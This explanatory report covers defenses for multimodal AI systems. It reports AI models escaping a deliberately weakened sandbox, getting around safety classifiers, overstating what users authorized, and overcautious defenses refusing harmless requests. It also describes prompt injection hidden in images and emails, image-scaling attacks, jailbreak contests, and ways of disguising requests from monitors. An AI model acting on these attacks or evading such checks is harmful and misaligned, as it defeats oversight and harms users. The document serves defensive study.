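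Converting an image to text can also add harmful content. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave Qwen2-VL a neutral request to describe a picture, and some of its captions contained religious hatred or racially biased history. A main model that receives only the caption cannot check it against the picture.

A correct transcript removes any advantage an attacker gained from an accent or manner of speaking, because the main model reads only words that anyone could have typed. A recording computed to attack the main model's audio encoder also has no effect on that model, though a similar recording might mislead the transcription software. Background speech, such as a television or a voicemail message, may appear in the transcript as if the customer had said it.

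For an agent that operates a computer, the accessibility tree is a ready-made text description of the screen. The web page's or program's developers supply most of its labels, so an outsider who controls part of a page can put words directly into the description, including words that never appear on the screen.

### Why planted instructions survive conversion

Suppose the supplier's invoice also includes an instruction in small print for any AI system to approve it at once. Character recognition copies the instruction exactly. A good caption quotes it too, because a captioner is supposed to report what the picture contains. In Gou and colleagues' published examples, the captions repeat the lettering in the picture almost word for word.

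Captions help against jailbreaks because they repeat an image's harmful words in plain text, which the model has been trained to refuse. An instruction to approve an invoice contains nothing harmful, so converting it to text doesn't help. Conversion may even make the attack more likely to succeed if the model reads text more reliably than small print in a picture.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require developers of Google's browser to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. They also forbid using models to sanitize data. Both rules apply to a model that captions images, so its captions should be trusted no more than the images themselves.

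The guidelines allow one way around this, which is to limit a model's output to simple types, such as a list of numbers. The router company could have a small model look at each photograph of a router and return only "off", "green", "amber" or "red" for each of the four lights, which leaves no room for an instruction. An invoice reader could likewise return a date, an amount and an account number, each in a fixed format. An attacker could still cause a false reading, and a false account number on an invoice could be expensive, but the attacker couldn't tell the main model what to do. However, users can ask only the questions that the company planned for. They couldn't ask about a scorched socket, for example, because the small model returns only the state of the lights.

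### Altering the picture before the model sees it

Some defenses keep the image but alter its pixels. Saving it again in a format such as JPEG discards fine detail, and adding noise changes every pixel slightly at random. Either may disrupt an adversarial image, which depends on exact pixel values. Neither does much to stop malicious instructions written in the image, because any change mild enough to keep legitimate text, such as an error message, readable also leaves those instructions readable.

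Zhang, Miao and colleagues found that blacking out random squares of each picture raised the share of adversarial images that LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted from 40.4% to 58.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary picture questions from 64.3% to 59.3%. Blacking out the squares least related to the question gave about the same protection (60.1%) and kept accuracy at 62.7%. However, a help-desk customer may not know which part of the photograph matters, so the typed question can be a poor guide to which squares are safe to cover.

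These figures come from images that attackers computed without the defense in mind. Attackers who know about a transformation can often allow for it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most existing defenses against manipulated image sizes were ineffective once the attack took account of the resizing, the defense and the model together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues note that some earlier defenses against adversarial images also did well only because the tests were weak. Re-encoding and noise take little computation but are probably only a minor obstacle to a capable attacker. They also matter less for a company that rents a closed model, because adversarial images made using other models seldom work on closed ones.

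Resizing images can itself create a security risk. Products that accept large images often shrink them automatically before the model reads them, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*. Shrinking combines many pixels into one, so a picture can look ordinary at full size and show something quite different when small. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, warned that the default settings of common computer vision systems were vulnerable to this kind of attack. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits used it to plant instructions in AI products already in use. The researchers first had to identify each product's resizing method, according to the firm's *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), so a single picture does not work on every product. A talk of the same name at Black Hat Europe lists audio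 transformations and other preparatory steps that attackers could also exploit.

CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. It also recommends showing users exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line and programming tools, where people often never see the processed picture. A preview would let a router customer notice an unexpected sentence in a screenshot. It would not reveal pixel changes too small to see, and it would not help when an agent fetches pictures with nobody watching.

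Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* notes that ordinary input checks may miss text that appears only after an image is shrunk. A filter should therefore examine the image after all transformations.

### Opening files away from the model

Re-encoding can also protect against files that exploit memory errors in the software that opens them, whatever the picture shows. Chromium's guidelines treat a model like any other program written in a language that allows memory errors, because code that runs models may include convenience functions for opening images, audio and video. The guidelines require developers to open such files in a sandbox, a process with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over can do little damage. Developers can run the whole model in the sandbox, or open the file there and pass only a simple, safe format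 to the process that runs the model.

To apply the second option, the router company could use a small isolated program to receive the customer's file, unpack it and write out a plain grid of color values with a fixed maximum width and height. The program has no access to customer records or the network. The company's main server reads only the grid, never the original file. If the file exploits a flaw in the decoder, the attacker gains control of a process that contains only one customer's photograph.

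Opening files in a sandbox removes much of the risk from decoder flaws and lets customers keep sending pictures. The sandbox may have flaws too, so an organization that expects attackers like the buyers of mercenary spyware may still prefer to refuse the files. Malicious files alone are probably not a good enough reason for the router company to give up images.

Chromium's guidelines make an exception for text. They do not count input handling as complex processing if the model only tokenizes a string before computing an answer. The exemption covers only memory errors, since the guidelines still treat the model's output as untrustworthy if the text came from an attacker.

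Simplifying the file does not change its content. An adversarial image is still adversarial when reduced to a grid of color values, and a planted instruction is still legible. The company needs another control for these attacks.

### Filters that classify the input

An input filter can be a separate model that reads each request and decides whether the main model should see it. Companies already use many such filters for text, but a text-only filter can miss a harmful request written in a picture. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests first as text and then as ordinary lettering in a picture. Two text-only filters blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests and none of the pictures. A multimodal filter blocked 99 in each form.

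The text-only filters could not judge the pictures because they never received them. They also blocked no harmless pictures. Pixtral 12B complied with 60% of the lettered requests without a filter, about 60% with the text-only filters, and 2% with the multimodal filter.

A model's own refusals can hide this gap. With another model and a text-only filter in place, 91 of 100 answers to lettered requests were refusals, but all 91 came from the model itself. An operator should therefore count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. It should also check what its software passes to the filter. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, for example, describes a toolkit that supports only the text versions of Meta's Llama Guard filters, because its checking function accepts only text. Software that scans pictures for text can also miss writing that the model can read.

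*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of current multimodal filters. It combines about 184,000 samples from 37 sources and tests 15 models as filters, some general-purpose and others trained for filtering. The table shows image results for four of the models and the average for all 15. The first two columns are detection rates, and the last three are false positive rates.

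| Filter | Harmful lettering caught (%) | Harmful combinations of harmless text and picture caught (%) | Ordinary harmless pictures flagged (%) | Harmless pictures with suspicious wording flagged (%) | Blank pictures flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90 | 58 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99 | 71 | 2 | 37 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MultiGuard | 100 | 51 | 0 | 84 | 79 |
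| Average of all 15 | 78 | 39 | 17 | 46 | 26 |

MultiGuard caught every lettered request, but it also flagged 79% of blank pictures, so it can't have been responding to what the pictures showed. OmniGuard-7B rarely flagged anything harmless but missed nearly all the harmful combinations. The two general-purpose models balanced detection against false alarms better than either. Larger models tended to score higher, so the strongest models available now may do better than any in the table.

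The suspicious wording that Wang and colleagues paired with harmless pictures consisted of phrases common in published jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps for the activity in the picture. Router customers write much the same thing when they send a photograph of a setup guide and ask for the steps. A company that measured false positives only on ordinary picture questions would expect MiMo-V2.5 to flag 1% of harmless pictures, then find that it flagged many more on the help desk.

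Detection also depends on the modality and the attack. When the harmful content was in the video alone, with no accompanying text, the filters caught 42% of it on average, compared with 89% for images and 90% for audio. In another set of recordings that disguised jailbreaks with distorted speech, they caught 60%. An operator who accepts video might do better to check a few still frames, though this would miss any harmful content that appears only between those frames.

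Screening is difficult partly because a question about a picture can be ambiguous until the model answers it. *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, Microsoft's catalog page for an older Meta filter, gives the example "how do I buy this", which is innocent or not depending on the picture. The filter did better at classifying answers than requests.

Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and reads the text and picture together, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. In Meta's own tests, reproduced on an NVIDIA model page, it caught only 41% of the harmful cases that involved a single picture, even when judging answers, and had a false positive rate of 9%. It misses too many cases for a company to rely on it alone.

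Training a filter to catch more attacks can make it flag more harmless input. After Wang and colleagues trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni-30B as a filter, its score for detecting jailbreaks rose by 21 points on a 100-point scale, but its average score on the tests with suspicious wording and blank input fell by 12 points.

### Q-MLLM

Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Q-MLLM*, which they presented at a security conference in 2026, change the model so that image vectors come from fixed tables, as text vectors do, instead of varying continuously. Their encoder divides a picture into 576 squares and computes a vector H_j for each. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest one in a table of 16,000 entries e_i, choosing the entry

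k_j = argmin_i |H_j − e_i|².

A slight change in the pixels usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the language model receives the same input. Gradients therefore give an attacker little help, since a change in the picture has no effect unless it is large enough to switch an entry. In the team's tests, an attack that kept improving against an ordinary model stopped improving after about 250 steps.

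The system also filters pictures by matching a summary of each whole picture to one of 128 further entries. The team ran a few hundred labeled pictures through the encoder beforehand and marked an entry as harmful if more than 60% of the pictures matched to it belonged to one harmful category. The system rejects any new picture that matches a marked entry.

Q-MLLM resisted an average of 98.4% of jailbreaks with images, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5, the open model whose design it follows. The tests included adversarial images and harmful lettering. Against the attack by Qi and colleagues, one of 40 harmful prompts got through, and the model also complied with that prompt when it came without a picture. The filter did less well on harmful pictures with an innocent request to describe them:

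| Defense | Harmful pictures refused or answered safely (%) | Harmless pictures flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (filter) | 49.1 | 3.4 |
| ECSO | 52.8 | 10.7 |
| SafeCLIP (filter) | 66.8 | 3.2 |
| Q-MLLM | 75.9 | 3.6 |

The "harmful" categories here include alcohol, cigarettes and knives as well as pornography and gore, so a kitchen shop would have to change them before using the filter. ECSO's false positive rate of 10.7% is more than twice the highest rate in its original tests, which shows how much these rates depend on the pictures.

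The defense adds little delay, with an average answer taking 1.18 seconds instead of 1.13. Its effect on accuracy depends on the task. Q-MLLM scored 5 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on science questions with pictures, but 4 to 6 points lower on a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there. Rounding each square to the nearest table entry discards detail, so the loss of accuracy might be greater for a help desk that needs to read small labels than it was on these benchmarks.

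This approach requires training or adapting the model, so a company that rents one can't use it. The experiments also used small models. Zhao and colleagues say they can't guarantee protection against attacks that search at random instead of following gradients. The near-perfect scores may fall once attackers design methods specifically for systems that use fixed tables.

### Good scores from refusing too much

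A defense can score well on collections of harmful requests without being able to tell harmful from harmless, because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. Guo, Jiao and colleagues found this problem in defenses based on further training and in those based on added instructions. The trained defense cut the success rate of lettered jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5-13B from 92.9% to zero, but models with either defense often refused even to describe a harmless picture.

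Guo, Jiao and colleagues then showed how easily the usual measurement can overstate a defense's success. Many studies count an attack as a failure if the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The team told three models to add those words after answering every question, and the measured attack success rate dropped almost to zero. On a set of harmless questions, the best model appeared to refuse every time, although it was still answering nearly as accurately as before. The team also found that scoring by key phrases and scoring by an earlier version of Llama Guard agreed about as often as chance would predict.

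Zhang, Guan and colleagues report a similar problem. In their tests of commercial models, the defense with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models. A company comparing filters should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same settings, measured on pictures like those its customers send.

In the earlier example, the router company solved 13 fewer problems a month when it refused all 60 pictures. If a filter instead wrongly blocks 2% of pictures at random, and those customers then type their questions, the company loses 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 solved problems a month, or about one every four months. At the 46% average false positive rate for suspicious wording, it would lose about six a month, nearly half the loss from refusing every picture.

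A flag is also weak evidence against a customer. Suppose a larger company receives 10,000 pictures a month, of which ten are harmful, and uses a filter that catches 90% of harmful pictures and flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful pictures and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged pictures are harmful. The company could reasonably ask a flagged customer to describe the problem in words, but it would not be reasonable to close the account.

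Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a method, tested on four multimodal filters, that makes them classify safe inputs as unsafe. A third party could use a similar method to get an honest customer's pictures refused. A company that falls back on typed questions would lose less from such an attack than one whose service needs the picture.

None of these filters protects well against prompt injection. *Omni-UBench* covers ten categories of harm, including fraud, hate speech and cybersecurity threats, but not instructions planted by a third party. The company could train a filter to detect instructions in images, but it could also block harmless screenshots of setup guides, many of which are almost entirely instructions.

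## Checking answers and limiting actions instead

The router company's help desk replies in text, whether a customer types a question, attaches a photograph or sends a recording. If a jailbreak succeeds, the harmful instructions appear in that text. The company could therefore accept every kind of input and check the reply with an output classifier, a separate model or probe that judges the main model's answer and can block it. An attacker who switches from images to typing still faces the same check, so substitution is much less of a problem than with a text-only restriction.

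Checking answers is simplest for models that output only text, as Anthropic says Claude does. If a model can also produce images or speech, those need checking too.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain the properties of household chemicals, but it may not help anyone acquire restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and software translates them, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on these examples.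 To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 system has one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token the main model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user may already have read the opening, but a dangerous procedure usually takes more than a sentence or two to explain. In testing, a programming error in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on that error.

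Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. About 183 of them actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a method that got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is far too much for a real product.

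A revised version, built to block chemical weapons information, was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that this version cut the success rate of thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so the system would refuse a chemistry teacher more often than a router customer.

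Anthropic then let the public attack the system for a week in February 2025. It answered at least one of eight forbidden questions for 339 people, who held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days. Then four people did, one with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

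A developer can normally update a classifier without retraining the main model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks a particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. The figure covers only this known technique, so an operator can't use it to predict how well the classifier would block a new one.

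### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long text and have the model assemble it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Such tricks often make the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

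The new design replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This combined classifier uses about 50% more computation than the older pair, so the team added a lighter first stage that screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed. If ψ is the vector of the model's internal state at some token, the probe computes

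p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over neighboring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set it off. When the probe raises an alarm, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the separate classifier reads the conversation and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination did better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. A company that rents its model can't add a probe, since it has no access to the internal states, but it can ask whether the supplier runs one.

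The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost of checking, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
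| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then the full one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and full classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% extra computation and cuts refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Still, refusing one request in 2,000 is a small loss compared with refusing every picture.

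Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which did not work on all eight questions. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version is therefore probably harder to break than the oldest, but one success is too little evidence to rank it above the two intermediate designs.

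Developers still have to decide how cautious a classifier should be. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 to block some requests it considers harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Such margins can shrink as classifiers improve. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust. If so, most of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

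### Evidence on image input

Neither paper measures how well the classifiers stop jailbreaks that use images. Some of the testers in 2025 put text inside pictures, but Sharma and colleagues don't report separate results for those attempts. Their automated test used known jailbreak strategies and changes to the text such as translation, ciphers and rewording. Cunningham and colleagues don't mention image input. Anthropic describes extensive tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, including about 6,500 requests from one outside team, but doesn't mention images there either.

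The claim that answer checks work for every modality therefore rests mainly on reasoning. The reasoning is convincing for a long answer that is dangerous by itself, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, because the words are the same whether the request was typed or photographed. It is weaker for short answers that depend on the picture. In the earlier example of the photograph from the edge of a roof, "yes" is a dangerous answer, but a classifier that reads only text would label it harmless. A similar problem could arise when someone photographs two laboratory samples and asks which one to keep.

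A probe may do better in such cases, since it reads internal states that the model computed from both the picture and the words. But *MMAligner* found that harmful pictures often produced different internal states in open models than harmful text did, so a probe trained on text could miss them. Other answer checks have also had mixed results on requests with pictures. The models in the original ECSO tests were good at recognizing harmful answers, while Llama Guard 4 missed most harmful cases with a single picture. An operator that relies on an answer check should test it with the same harmful requests as text and as pictures, and compare how many answers it blocks.

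### Monitors that ignore images

In 2023 and 2024, AI safety researchers Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether monitoring could prevent catastrophic misuse even if models remained easy to jailbreak. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* sets out Greenblatt's proposal, which began as a comment on a post by O'Gara. The developer would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a second model with that knowledge to people who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several monitors would check the requests and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone they caught seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model would permanently lose access, and suspected weapon makers would also be reported to the police.

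O'Gara thought the growth of multimodal systems might challenge this plan more than new attacks on text would. He argued that models that read images are much harder to defend, and that attacks might eventually get past monitors more than 95% of the time.

Greenblatt replied that some of the monitors could ignore images. Dangerous biology advice is usually recognizable from the answer, so a monitor doesn't need to see the picture that prompted it. This moves the text-only restriction from the main model to the monitor. Users can still send pictures, and an adversarial image can't act directly on a monitor that never receives it, though it could still get the main model to disguise its answer.

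He also conceded that a monitor judges less well when it sees less. In related work, he and his colleagues had considered asking a monitor to find planted flaws in code without telling it what the code was for. Withholding the purpose makes it harder for an untrustworthy model to coordinate with the monitor, but even an honest monitor then struggles to tell whether the code is wrong.

Later results from Cunningham and colleagues support this concession. Letting the classifier read the request along with the answer halved the rate of serious jailbreaks. If an attacker puts the key to a disguise in a picture, a monitor that ignores pictures has the same weakness as the older answer classifier, which received only the innocent names. The natural solution is to run both kinds of monitor and act when either flags a request. If each wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the two together wrongly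 flag at most 0.1%, which seems acceptable.

### Why catching 5% of queries might be enough

Greenblatt's plan doesn't require monitors to be very accurate. Suppose someone needs 100 answers to make a biological weapon, and each query has a 5% chance of being caught, independently of the others. The chance of catching the person before they finish is

1 − 0.95^100 = 1 − 0.0059 ≈ 99.4%.

In this example, the developer can have people read 0.1% of all queries, and the monitors select the ones most likely to be dangerous. If the 0.1% were picked at random instead, each dangerous query would have only a 0.1% chance of being caught, and the chance of stopping the person sending them would fall to 9.5%.

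Even an attack that gets past the monitors 95% of the time leaves the 5% that the calculation needs. O'Gara's worry is serious if attacks do much better than that, or if the attacker needs fewer answers:

| Chance of catching each query | 10 queries needed | 30 queries needed | 100 queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

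Greenblatt thinks a few very good answers probably wouldn't help a would-be terrorist much, but says this could be a crux. The risk also depends on how many people try. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly 70%. He proposes closing the service or greatly improving the monitoring once more than three police investigations are open.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Someone who finds a way past the monitors can use it again, as the winner of Anthropic's public contest did on all eight questions. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that the monitors never catch, and the monitors have a 5.6% chance of catching each query from the other nine. The average chance per query is still 5%, but the share of attackers who finish rises from 0.6% to about 10%.

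An average success rate can be badly misleading, as Anthropic's published results on prompt injection show. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With a detector for planted instructions switched on, 2.05% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that number would be about 39 (1 − 0.9795^200 = 98.4% of scenarios). The successes were concentrated in some scenarios, which helped the defender in this test. Concentration helps the attacker in Greenblatt's calculation, however, because some people may go entirely undetected.

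On the other hand, an attacker has to find a reliable method before using it, and can be caught while looking for one. Participants in the public contest averaged nearly 900 chats each, and a developer that banned people after one confirmed attempt would probably have stopped most of them early. Attackers could practice on an open model instead, but this may help less with computed images, which rarely work on other models.

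A ban is useful only if people can't easily return. The router company can't ask customers for passports, and anyone it bans can write again from a new email address. But it can block every answer that isn't about routers, which is easier than defining every possible harm. Greenblatt suggests a similar rule for the biology service, which would reject questions about anything other than biology. Monitoring by the developer doesn't help with an open model that attackers run on their own computers.

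### Harm that no single answer reveals

Attackers can also divide a forbidden task into parts that are each allowed. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help them exploit known software flaws. In ten sessions they split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules permit, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Neither a check on single answers nor a text-only restriction would have stopped this.

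Prompt injection is a more common version of the problem. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction for an agent to forward the last month of internal messages to the sender. Forwarding messages is an ordinary action, harmful here only because the user didn't ask for it, so a classifier trained to recognize weapons advice would be unlikely to flag it.

Anthropic uses two other checks against such attacks. Probes look for planted instructions in whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, before the model acts on it. A separate classifier then examines the action the model is about to take and can block it. The table gives results for Fable 5.1. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer tests and ten in the browser test.

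| Test | Without these checks: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | With checks: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first three rows used only the probes, and the browser test used both checks. In the two coding tests, the probes lowered the attacks' success rate by about 78%, but the stronger attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. This matters because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. The coding tests were unusually hard on the model because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 110 scenarios, but the attacks had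 been developed against an older model without these checks. Even for attacks of that kind, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%.

All the successful coding attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request. In the first coding test, this happened for 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The safeguard against misuse therefore passed work to a model that was easier to mislead, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the flagged requests may have contained the more aggressive attacks. Still, an operator should test the whole system as customers will use it, including any substitute models.

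Unlike the jailbreak tests, these tests included images, because agents that operate a computer or browser see screenshots. They don't show clearly whether screenshots make an agent easier to mislead. In the table, operating a computer was much safer than coding. On a separate set of attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, operating a computer was riskier, with a success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts compared with 0.3% for coding. VentureBeat reports an even larger gap in that direction for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack succeeded in a coding environment, but on a graphical screen 17.8% of single attempts did, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. All of these attacks were planted instructions, so they are weak evidence about computed images.

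The choice of model again makes a large difference. After 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test, attackers' overall success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most other developers' models. The route of an attack matters too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely followed malicious instructions in a direct chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

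### Limiting what an agent can do

Probes and classifiers sometimes miss an attack, so it is safer to assume that some planted instructions will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. If n hostile inputs reach an agent in a year and a share s of them succeed, each doing at most L in damage, the yearly damage is at most n × s × L. A text-only restriction lowers n, while limits on the agent's permissions lower L whether the instruction came in a picture, a recording or a typed message.

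Suppose 20 injections a year succeed at the router company, all through pictures, and each can trigger a refund of up to €400, so the company could lose up to €8,000 a year. A text-only restriction that prevents half of them would reduce the maximum loss to €4,000. Capping automatic refunds at €80, the price of one router, would reduce it to €1,600 and let customers keep sending photographs. The company would also need a daily limit on total refunds, or an attacker could ask for many small ones.

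Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The help desk's agent should be able to open only the account of the customer it is talking to, so that a hostile screenshot can't make it reveal someone else's address. It also doesn't need general internet access. If it can connect only to the company's order system, it can't send data to an outside server even if an attacker misleads it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is based on the same idea. An agent that does research on the web can't work under that limit, so it should have less access to private data.

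Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions or get around one that is weakly enforced. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could complete only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Even 3.1% is too high for a company to rely on the model to stay inside the sandbox. The problem seems much rarer in everyday use, where Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorized.

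The company can require a person to approve each action that is expensive or hard to reverse. The approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the order system, since a misled model might describe the payment incorrectly. Approval works best when it is rare. An employee who has to confirm 200 refunds a day will soon stop reading them, but one who sees only the ten largest can check each against the customer's record.

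None of these limits prevents a wrong answer. A planted instruction could make the help desk give customers a scammer's phone number, and an answer classifier would probably not flag it. The company can use ordinary software to remove every link and phone number that isn't on its own list. It has no such list for the help desk's other statements, so if a planted instruction made the model misstate the warranty, the false statement would still reach the customer.

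## What standards and laws ask, and whether governments should require text-only input

The closest existing rule to a text-only restriction is a clause in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Provision 3.1.2 requires developers to manage the security risks of models whose "superfluous functionalities" add risk, and gives the example of a multimodal model in a system that uses only one modality. The clause would cover the router company's help desk if it takes only typed questions but runs on a model that can also read pictures.

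Provision 3.1.2 does not require the company to remove image input. The company can manage the risk by blocking images, or by testing what they do and accepting the result. The provision also does not apply to a modality that the system needs, so it no longer covers image input once the company decides that it wants photographs of scorched sockets. It therefore covers the easiest case, in which users lose nothing when image input is removed because the system has no use for it. Other provisions still apply, such as the duty to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.

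The Code is voluntary. For those who choose to follow it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. As a cyber security code, the Code deals more with attacks on AI systems than with people who use them to do harm.

Developers, who include anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, are responsible for unused functions. Companies that deploy a system are "system operators", and one company can be both. The router company rents its model but writes the help-desk software around it, so it is probably both. If it bought a finished help desk, the vendor would have the duty under provision 3.1.2. The company would still have to analyze threats to its system and choose controls, and provision 3.1.3 lets it consider cost and its own tolerance for risk.

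Provision 3.1.1 requires a new threat analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting that creates a security risk. A company whose help desk has accepted only typed questions would need one before it switched on image upload.

### The government's implementation guide

The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide to the Code. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for four kinds of project. Two of them, a chatbot built on a rented model and a provider that sells access to a multimodal model, resemble the router company and its supplier.

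Provision 2.1 of the Code requires a company to document why it needs an AI system before building one. The guide suggests that the provider check that the business needs advanced multimodal capabilities and has considered their risks. A chatbot builder who only needs simple summarization or sentiment analysis should consider whether a specialized algorithm would work instead of a language model.

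Under provision 3.1 of the guide, the chatbot builder should include unused functions in its threat analysis. A builder that uses a multimodal model only for language should work out what could happen if someone sent it images. This is good advice for the router company, because a customer can still send a picture straight to the programming interface even if the upload button is hidden.

The more specific suggestions under 3.1.2 are that a text-based support chatbot should use "guardrails or API blocking" to turn off unused features such as speech-to-text, and that a provider should offer customers who need only text a separate API from the one that accepts images.

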